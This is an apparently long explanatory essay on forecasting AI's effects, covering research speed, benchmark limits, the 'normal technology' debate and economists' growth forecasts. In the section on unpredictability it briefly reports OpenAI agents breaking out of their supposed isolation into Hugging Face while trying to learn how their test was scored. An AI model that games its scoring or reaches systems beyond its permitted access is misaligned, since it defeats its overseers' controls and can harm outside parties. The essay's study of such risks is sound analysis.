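Research would probably not speed up that much overnight. If the pace rose steadily from one to five times today's over the decade, it would average three times, and the forecast would face thirty years of discovery. Experiments would reduce the figure further. Suppose that half the time needed for a discovery goes on reading, reasoning and analysis, and the other half on experiments, and that AI makes only the first half five times as fast. The discovery then takes

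0.5/5 + 0.5 = 0.6

of the time it took before, so ten years would contain about 17 years of discovery. Even if the reasoning took no time at all, they would contain only 20.

Narayanan and Kapoor put much weight on this limit. In a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered games such as chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could extend each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever learning requires experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress comes from AI's inefficient use of data, and that efficiency may improve.

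That answer works well for driving but less well for drugs. If a side effect takes five years to appear, even a researcher who learns very efficiently from data has to wait five years to see it. AI might shorten the wait by finding an early warning sign in patients' blood, or it might help laboratories run more trials at once. Running more trials would produce more discoveries per year even if each took as long as before, provided somebody paid for the trials.

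Regulation and adoption cause further delay, because most discoveries change the world only when people use them. Suppose a discovery typically takes eight years to get from the laboratory through approval and into wide use. Then only discoveries made in the first two years of a ten-year forecast can have wide effects before it ends. At five times the pace we would have without AI, those two years contain ten years' worth of discovery, and at the slower pace that experiments allow, they contain a little over three. Everything else that comes into wide use during the decade was already in a laboratory when the forecaster started, so a diligent forecaster could have asked about it.

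These limits hardly apply where experiments run on computers and nobody has to approve the results. Genewein and colleagues list recent work by AI, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and draft fixes for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. Much of this evidence comes from the companies that built the AI. An attacker who finds a security hole can use it the same day, so forecasters have to allow for nearly the full acceleration in cybersecurity, but much less of it in medicine.

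Faster discovery can also help forecasters, because some discoveries reveal harms. If chemists had worked out the chlorine cycle nine years after CFCs went on sale instead of more than forty, they could have warned people before the boom in spray cans.

### Predictable results, unpredictable steps

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, partly with moves that experts did not expect. Its makers could predict that it would probably win, but they could not have predicted each move without playing as well as it did.

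A move in Go changes only the position on the board, so only the result of the game matters. An AI agent with access to computers can affect many other things while pursuing its goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored. That aim was predictable, because the agents were trained to get high scores, but the harm came from the steps they took to achieve it.

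In an essay for a contest on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the difficulty of predicting advanced AI systems the "prediction problem". They argue that to know a system is safe, people need a method for predicting whether running it will lead to acceptable outcomes, such as humanity's survival. They consider this more fundamental than the alignment problem, the problem of building AI whose goals match ours, because finding out whether an AI's goals match ours requires predicting what it will do.

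People could predict that AlphaGo would win without predicting its every move because they knew its goal. That knowledge is hard to get for a system that has learned its goals in training. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may actually have learned to prefer red floors, and it may start painting the floor red once it has paint. Using a system's "goal" to predict its behaviour is circular if the goal is only a summary of how it has behaved. Nobody knows how to write a goal directly into today's systems, either.

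*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that an agent cannot predict what a more intelligent one will do, because its own model of the world is worse. It recommends trying to predict an AI system's goals instead, and warns that these predictions must become more precise as systems become more capable, because a more capable system can do more damage pursuing a slightly wrong goal. The claim about actions is too strong if it covers every kind of prediction. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict that they will be legal and that the grandmaster will win.

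Another argument is mathematical. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. An AI could be built to run some other program and hurt people if that program ever stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell, for every program, whether it stops, which mathematicians have proved impossible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it works as a calculator, yet engineers still build reliable calculators. As with MacIntyre's use of Church's theorem, the proof rules out only a method that works in every case.

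Their own argument is meant to apply to a single highly intelligent system:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty what it will decide before it has thought the matter through.
2. If a simple procedure could predict whether the system will act safely, the system could run the procedure on itself and so know its decision in advance.
3. Therefore no such procedure exists.

They defend the first step as intuitively plausible and admit that they cannot derive it from anything more basic. They also concede that the argument does not rule out probable predictions. People can often predict their own decisions with fair confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

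The argument also leaves out predictions that do not depend on what the system decides. If a program can only print a whole number from 1 to 10, anyone can predict that its answer will be in that range, however cleverly it reasons. The program can predict this too, without cutting its reasoning short. Similarly, an agent with no internet connection cannot send an email. Safety requires predicting some properties of a system's actions, and limiting what the system can do sometimes makes those predictions possible.

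Such a prediction is only as reliable as the limits it depends on. OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents, but they reached Hugging Face. Where the limits are uncertain, developers can instead test the system many times, but testing cannot easily show that a rare event is rare enough. If an agent does no harm in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses a day would lead to about 3,000 harmful acts a day. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did in the trials, which the red-floor example puts in doubt. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't succeed in showing that certainty is impossible, but they are right that nobody yet has a method with proven error margins for systems of this kind.

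### When the tests run out

Trends in AI's abilities are hard to extend because the tests used to measure them soon become too easy. According to Sarma and colleagues, models often reach top scores on leading tests within about two years of the tests' release. On the MMLU exam questions, the best score rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the experts' 90%. Once every leading model scores near the top, forecasters can no longer use the test to tell which is better or how fast they are improving. Some scores are also inflated because the questions have leaked into the training data or companies train their models for the test.

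METR tried to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring the length of tasks. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and have doubled faster more recently. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had tested had a time horizon of nearly five hours. In May 2026 METR estimated that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR published figures for another model in June but did not consider them robust.

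METR could write longer tasks, but to find out that a task takes a person a month, it needs someone to spend a month on it. The measure therefore gets slower and more expensive to extend as AI improves. Until METR extends it, forecasters cannot tell whether the trend of the past few years has continued, sped up or stopped.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. A forecaster could pick either figure as the latest point on a trend.

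Even with a perfect measure of an AI's capability, we could predict little about its use. Suppose an AI scores 99% on a test of the individual steps in booking a flight. If a booking takes 50 steps and the AI cannot recover from mistakes, it will finish only about 61% of bookings correctly, and few people would trust it with their money.

A review by Sarma and colleagues, published by RAND, found that most methods of forecasting AGI predict when someone will first demonstrate a capability. Fewer predict when people will use it widely or how society will change. Language models drafted most of the review's text and the researchers checked it, but this finding agrees with the older studies of technology forecasts, which also covered capabilities far better than effects.

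Even experts' forecasts of AI capability depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of fully automating labour only by 2116. It is hard to see why machines that were better at every task would need another 69 years before they could do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the survey's questions were framed, which suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

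### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known dispute over how quickly AI's effects will arrive is between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", both published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually.

They separate the invention of AI methods, innovation (turning the methods into products) and diffusion among users, and expect each to move at its own speed. They also divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. Language models are the invention, and an AI program for editing code is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the program to make simple apps. In adaptation, people and organisations change how they work, and software might become so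 cheap to write that everyone has programs made just for them.

Adaptation is usually the slowest stage, because it often requires many people to change at once. American factories became much more productive only two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though its drawbacks are well known. Because better AI does not remove such obstacles, they expect its effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving fast. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

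The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, thinks this view gives too much weight to cautious users. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones without asking anyone. The project thinks the pace depends on the most aggressive adopters, especially AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and good at using AI. If they use it to automate their own research within two to ten years, as the project expects, the resulting systems could help overcome the obstacles elsewhere.

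The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures probably come from different questions put to different doctors. Adoption also looks faster when measured by users than by hours. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hours are the better guide to AI's present effects on work, but they are less useful for judging its effects on politics or war, where a single conversation with a chatbot could influence an important decision.

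In July 2025 members of both groups met at a workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, its effects would not be normal at all. Three members of the *AI 2027* group gave median dates for it of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, and think building it would require long experience in the real world.

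Both sides expect early 2029 to look much like 2025, with AI passing most existing tests but perhaps still failing to book a flight reliably. If they are right, three years of observation may not show which theory to believe, so the signatories want researchers to develop measures that would distinguish the two futures sooner. One of their shared predictions already looks doubtful. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list come close to independent discovery, depending on what counts as science and how much help the AI had.

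Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about speed. If they are right, people will have more time to notice AI's effects and respond, but may still not foresee them. Cars spread over decades, and their effects on cities and air still surprised people. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if its capabilities stop improving. Slow diffusion is therefore a better argument for adaptable institutions than for confidence in forecasts.

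### What is easier than before

Forecasters of AI have some advantages that people who studied earlier technologies lacked. Companies record every use of an online AI system from its first day, whereas nobody measured CFCs in the air until they had been on sale for about forty years. Usage records can quickly correct a misleading impression. OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, attracted great attention when they appeared, but nearly a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Most of these records belong to the companies, though, and they show what people asked but not what happened afterwards, such as whether a student who requested an essay learned less.

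Some of the inputs to AI also follow unusually regular trends. "Scaling laws" relate the amount of computing used in training to a model's error in predicting text. Typically, the error falls in proportion to a small power of the computing. If that power is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing multiplies the error by

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

so each tenfold increase cuts it by about 11%. These laws have held over a wide range, which helps companies plan, although Genewein and colleagues note that simple versions sometimes break down. They also don't show which new skills a given reduction in error will bring.

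Trends in cost may be more useful for foreseeing effects. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. If that continues, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Within a decade, a great many people would be able to afford whatever the most expensive AI can do now, even without further breakthroughs. Pierre Wack might have called that a predetermined element, as long as the trend holds.

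We can be much more confident that the cost will fall than about when it will reach a given level. If it fell to a third of its previous level each year instead of a quarter, the $1 billion task would still cost about $17,000 after ten years, and if it fell to a fifth, the task would cost about $100. The prices that companies charge for AI have fallen even faster than the estimate, but the records begin only in 2023. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a ten-year forecast based on three yearly changes has a typical error about 1.8 times as large as one based on 33 such changes.

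Forecasters also find out sooner whether they were right. The first predictions in *AI 2027* could be checked within a year, while a 1947 prediction of what highways would do to American cities would have taken decades to check. But quick results come mostly from things that change quickly, such as test scores, prices and revenue. Nobody can check a forecast of whether AI tutors change how children think or work as adults until those children grow up, and by then the tutors they used will be long out of date.

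## Why do experts who agree about AI's capabilities disagree about its economic effects?

Economists have long records of growth and employment and detailed models of both, but their forecasts of AI's effects differ widely. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts by economists and AI researchers since ChatGPT's launch range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of added annual growth over a decade. Some of this gap comes from different guesses about how capable AI will become. But people who assume the same capabilities still disagree about how much of the economy will use AI, how much money it will save, and whether the work it cannot do will hold back the rest.

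### A survey that separates the two questions

If one economist expects weak AI and another expects powerful AI that firms are slow to adopt, both may forecast 2% growth, and a survey that asks only about growth cannot tell them apart. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, therefore asked about capabilities and effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents gave the probability of each of three levels of AI at the end of 2030:

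- Slow progress: AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes.
- Moderate progress: AI completes almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and could replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
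- Rapid progress: no freelance programmer can outperform AI, which can also write a prize-winning novel, run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and finish years of research in days or months. Robots do housework and plumbing in any home, faster than most people.

These scenarios describe what AI can do about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost, but not whether anyone uses it. Respondents forecast growth, employment and other quantities assuming each scenario in turn, and also made an overall forecast that allowed for all three.

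On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The other groups surveyed gave similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, puts the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61% among economists, 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public.

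The economists were less prominent than the summary's word "leading" suggests. Karger and colleagues had hoped to include about 50 very well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two took part. About 3% of the 4,866 experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. They reweighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of the invited economists, but they could not correct for every difference between people willing to spend eight hours on a survey and their colleagues.

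### Powerful AI, ordinary growth

The table gives the economists' median forecasts for the United States. Total factor productivity measures how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output (GDP) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
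| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

The limited use of AI that economists expect, shown in the last row, explains much of the gap between the remarkable AI in the rapid scenario and the modest growth they forecast. Even if AI can outperform every freelance programmer in 2030, the median economist expects people to use it in less than a quarter of their working hours. In their written answers, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. They also mentioned obstacles such as shortages of chips and power, trade wars and an ageing population.

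*Groupthink*, a blog post drafted with help from AI, argues that these answers confuse two kinds of obstacle. A shortage of chips limits what AI can contribute, while an ageing population slows growth with or without AI. An economist who expects AI to add one percentage point to growth and ageing to subtract one would therefore forecast no change in growth, even though they expect a large effect from AI.

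For employment, Karger and colleagues tried to separate AI's effect from such other causes. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62% in February 2026 to 55% in 2050, a drop of 7 points. In the slow scenario it falls by 2.8 points, mostly for reasons such as ageing. The remaining 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million people, come to

0.042 × 270 million ≈ 11 million

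which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that a world with rapid AI might differ from one with slow AI in other ways too.

The median forecasts also come with wide uncertainty. For growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80% interval runs from 1.0% to 7.0% a year, which is the difference between an economy doubling in about 70 years and in about ten. The interval for the share of adults in the labour force runs from 45.5% to 61%, and its lower end would mean tens of millions of people had stopped working. AI experts expected faster growth, with a median of 5.3%, but no group's median was close to 30%.

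### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' forecasts (the average squared distance from their mean) into parts to find out where the economists disagreed. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters.

| | Chance of rapid AI | Growth if AI is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
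| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Both forecasters are also unsure of their growth figures, with a typical error of 0.9 points if AI is rapid and 0.6 otherwise. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Combine the forecasts. The average chance of rapid AI is 25%. Average growth is 7.6% if AI is rapid and 2.24% if it is not, with A counting for more in the rapid case because A thinks it more likely. The overall average is 3.58%.
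2. Measure how far apart the scenarios are: 0.25 × (7.6 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)² ≈ 5.39.
3. Find how much of that comes from disagreement about AI. Using the average growth figures for both forecasters, A would expect 4.38% and B 2.78%, purely because A thinks rapid AI is more likely. The variance between those two numbers is 0.65. The other 4.74 comes from A and B each being unsure which scenario will happen.
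4. Measure the variance inside the scenarios. A and B's disagreement about growth at a given level of AI contributes 0.19, and their own uncertainty about it contributes 0.47.

The total is about 6.05. A and B disagree mainly about AI's progress, which contributes 0.65, compared with 0.19 for its effects. The real economists disagree mainly about AI's effects.

| Share of the variance | A and B | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, labour force in 2050 |
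|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about effects | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about AI's progress | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI's progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at any given level of AI capability, not from disagreement between economists. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes about 5% of the variance to disagreement about capabilities, but nearly all of that 5% is each economist's uncertainty about AI's progress.

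Economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-median probability predicted only slightly higher economic growth than the others, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

### Is the disagreement really about AI?

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which compared published forecasts, including 1.5% of extra growth a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8% from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

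Cunningham and Karger's group may both be right about the people they studied. Despite the 0.3% in the table, the economists disagreed about AI's progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affected their growth forecasts because, on average, they expected growth to be only about one point higher in that scenario than in the others. The contribution to the variance depends on the square of that difference, so if they had expected rapid AI to add ten points, the same disagreement would have contributed about a hundred times as much. Whether powerful AI arrives therefore matters much more among people who expect it to have enormous effects than among economists who expect modest ones.

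Some disagreement about AI may also remain within each scenario. Two economists who both assume rapid progress might imagine different systems, one that barely fits the description and one that far exceeds it. The calculation would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this, but think the effect was limited because the written answers suggest that most respondents understood the scenarios similarly. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed that AI would be better at cognitive tasks, and that robots would improve more slowly, than the scenarios described.

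The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. This cannot explain much of the disagreement, because the median growth forecasts were 2.0% for the slow scenario and 2.6% for the moderate one.

The survey may have made the economists' views look more alike than they are, because respondents saw the average predictions of an earlier expert panel before giving their own probabilities. They also saw charts of past growth, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have kept the forecasts too close to historical rates.

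*Groupthink* calls the slow scenario too optimistic, because the literature reviews of PhD-student quality that it predicts by 2030 sound more like moderate progress. But recent tests suggest that the scenario is too pessimistic. It has AI completing half of eight-hour software jobs at the end of 2030, and Claude Mythos Preview had already passed that length on METR's test tasks by May 2026. Test tasks are usually better defined than paid work, so this does not prove that AI has already overtaken the slow scenario.

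In a related survey in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid AI a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the earlier survey. The growth forecasts were almost the same, at 2.5% overall and 3.0% in the rapid scenario. The two surveys had different respondents, so the higher probability may not mean that anyone changed their mind. But the overall growth forecast should barely change anyway, because adding ten percentage points to the chance of one extra point of growth raises expected growth by only 0.1 points.

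### How Acemoglu gets such a small number

The models behind the published forecasts show where economists part ways. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). As *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out, his complicated model reduces to a very simple equation:

productivity gain = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving

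For example, if tasks that make up a tenth of the economy's costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources.

Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That gives 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of the economy. In the experiments he relied on, AI reduced labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on each affected task is about 14.4%. The gain over ten years is therefore

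0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66%, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

According to Karger and colleagues, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different assumptions about adoption and about which tasks are profitable to automate, and arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. The following illustrative figures, which are not Aghion and Bunel's, show how Acemoglu's equation can produce a number in that range.

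| Inputs | Gain over ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| AI can affect 60% of tasks, not 20% | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| Using AI is profitable for 80% of those tasks, not 23% | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| AI saves 50% of labour costs, not 27% | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| The first two changes together | 6.9% | 0.67 |
| All three together | 12.8% | 1.2 |

No single change is enough, but because the inputs are multiplied together, three moderately optimistic assumptions give a result almost twenty times as large as Acemoglu's. The table also shows how people who agree about capabilities can disagree about effects. If two economists both think AI can affect 60% of tasks, but one expects firms to use it for 23% of those tasks and the other expects 80%, they will forecast 0.20 and 0.67 points a year respectively.

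But adoption depends partly on capability. A more reliable system needs less checking, so firms will find it profitable in more jobs. Acemoglu's inputs also came from studies of much weaker AI than today's, which is a reason to raise them, but we can't tell from the equation by how much.

The median economist in Karger's survey forecasts that, if AI progresses rapidly, productivity growth in 2030 will be about one percentage point above its recent level. That is within Aghion and Bunel's range. It is somewhat more than the 0.65 points that computers arguably added in the late 1990s, and far less than an economy would need to grow at 30% a year.

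Acemoglu's equation gives a one-off gain. Once every firm has made the saving, productivity is higher but grows no faster than before. Aghion and Bunel likewise think the extra growth will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper is that it omits such effects. It argues that even a mild change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing to make discoveries, could double productivity growth.

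### Growth that feeds on itself

Economists use "explosive growth" to mean economic growth far above the historical norm, often 30% a year or more. Models that produce it start from the fact that people can build machines much faster than they can raise and train workers. If machines can do nearly all work, including research, a feedback loop becomes possible. More output pays for more machines, some of those machines do research, and their discoveries raise output further. Today the loop is weak because a richer society does not automatically have more researchers.

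Whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Suppose, as a simplification, that output rises only through research, and that each doubling of output pays for twice as many machine researchers. Then:

- If the next doubling needs the same amount of research as the last, it takes half as long.
- If it needs twice as much research, it takes just as long, and growth stays steady.
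- If it needs four times as much, it takes twice as long, and growth slows.

In the first case, an economy that doubles in 20 years, growing at 3.5% a year, next doubles in ten years and then in five. After 35 years it is doubling every two and a half years, which means growth of about 32% a year. The times add up to

20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 40 years

so output would be infinite in the fortieth year. That is impossible, which means that something must slow the economy down before then. The dispute is over whether this would happen before growth became explosive or after.

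Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe GATE, a model that their colleagues at Epoch AI and others designed to connect the views of economists and AI developers. In it, growth surges more easily than they had expected. This is evidence about what follows from the model's assumptions, but no economy has yet been automated enough to test them.

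### The work that does not get cheaper

The main argument against explosive growth is that the remaining human work would become a bottleneck. Suppose that producing anything requires a fixed mixture of tasks, and that AI makes tasks accounting for 80% of costs free. The other 20% cost as much as before, so the economy can produce at most

1 / 0.20 = 5

times as much from the same resources. If that takes 20 years, output grows by about 8.4% a year, which would be extraordinary but well short of 30%. If only 5% of costs remained, the limit would be 20 times, and reaching it in ten years would mean growth of 35% a year. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much work is left over and how fast AI takes on the rest.

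People also tend to spend a smaller share of their money on things that have become cheap. Suppose AI raises productivity by 10% a year in industries that account for half of all spending, and other industries do not improve. Overall productivity then grows by 5% a year. If falling prices reduce the improving industries' share of spending to a fifth, overall growth drops to 2%, even though AI still raises productivity in those industries by 10% a year. Economists call the underlying problem Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as health care become relatively expensive.

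This argument works well for AI that can write and reason but cannot move things. It is less convincing for the rapid scenario, where robots can do almost any job in a home or factory. For that scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that some economists in Karger's survey also pointed to the years needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has. But no country has had machines that could replace most of its workers either, so the historical record is a weaker guide than usual.

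Anyone who predicts explosive growth has to explain how machines would quickly overcome planning laws, shortages of materials and customers' preference for dealing with people. Anyone who predicts 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario has to explain which human tasks would remain important enough to hold back growth, and why capable robots would not soon shorten construction times.

In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu describe the dispute as one between people who work on AI, many of whom expect dramatic change, and economists, many of whom doubt it. But Karger and colleagues found that the differences between groups were small compared with the differences within them, so an expert's profession is a poor guide to their forecast.

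### Young workers

AI has been in wide use long enough for researchers to look for its effects on jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. The actual fall could be smaller. If employment in the comparison group grew by 5%, for example, employment of these young workers would have fallen by about 9%. In an August 2026 update, the same researchers put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers.

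Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark. If AI were the cause, one would expect a larger decline among young people at firms that had adopted it, but the decline was not linked to whether a firm had done so. Something else may have reduced hiring in these occupations, such as weaker demand for what they produce. The Danish comparison cannot rule out AI, however, because firms that had not adopted it may have held back from hiring in the expectation that they soon would.

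Evidence on pay is also hard to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite work by Scott Davis at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who found that employment in the most exposed industries had lagged since late 2022 while wages there had not fallen. That would fit firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. But average pay can then rise without anyone getting a raise. A firm with two juniors on $50,000 and two seniors on $100,000 has an average salary of $75,000, which rises to $100,000 when the juniors leave.

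Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the American economy had stayed broadly stable. This is compatible with a real effect on beginners, because they are a small part of the workforce. If young people in exposed occupations held 1% of all jobs, a 13% fall in their employment would remove about one job in 770. Ordinary monthly changes in the national figures would hide a loss of that size.

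These studies therefore give fairly good evidence that young workers in some occupations are struggling, but much weaker evidence that AI is the reason. They also cannot show whether beginners are the first of many groups to be affected or the only one. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar firms that adopt AI at different times and see whether hiring changes after adoption and whether the effect spreads to older workers.

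### From code to downloads

Software shows more clearly how a gain in one task carries through to a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the highest figure, coding activity rose to 2.8 times its previous level and releases to 1.3 times, so each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

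This is roughly what the bottleneck argument implies. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, and writing code faster does little to speed up those steps. An economist who multiplied the gain in coding by the number of programmers would badly overestimate the gain in useful software.

Some of the extra code may instead have improved existing programs without leading to a new release, and some may belong to unfinished projects. Downloads are also an incomplete measure of value, because a program with few users can save one company a lot of money. The case for lasting bottlenecks, at least in software, will be stronger if releases do not begin to catch up with coding activity as AI gets better at testing and reviewing code.

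Even perfect data from 2025 and 2026 could not settle whether AI will cause explosive growth. In the models that predict it, the feedback becomes strong only once machines can do nearly all research without people. Until then, these models, like Acemoglu's equation, are compatible with small effects on the whole economy.

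## Can AI systems improve the prediction of consequences?

AI systems can now forecast elections, prices and political decisions a few months ahead about as well as skilled people can. That does not show that they can foresee the effects of a new technology, which take longer to unfold and involve more steps. They might still help foresee some effects that people miss, because they can read far more of the scientific literature than any person or committee.

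### How a language-model forecaster works

A language-model forecaster is usually an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that organises its research. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design. Suppose someone asks whether a company will file to sell shares to the public before 15 March.

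1. The model writes search queries. The program retrieves news articles and ranks them by relevance.
2. The model reads the best ones and reasons its way to a probability. The forecasting website Metaculus instructs its own systems to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one story that would lead to each answer. The instructions add that the world usually changes slowly.
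3. The program repeats this several times, often with different models.
4. It combines the answers, for example by taking the median.

Some systems add more steps. The one built by the company Cassi AI also breaks the question into smaller ones, and another model reviews the reasoning and gives the final probability.

Combining forecasts helps only if most of them are good. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the best single system scored −4.51 and teams of the best two to ten scored around −2 (higher is better). Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. It is less clear why some systems forecast better than others. Metaculus's *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* compared 33 features of the systems with their scores. Systems that checked prediction markets or similar questions tended to score better, but none of the 33 links was statistically significant after correcting for the number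 tested.

### Level with skilled people, a few months ahead

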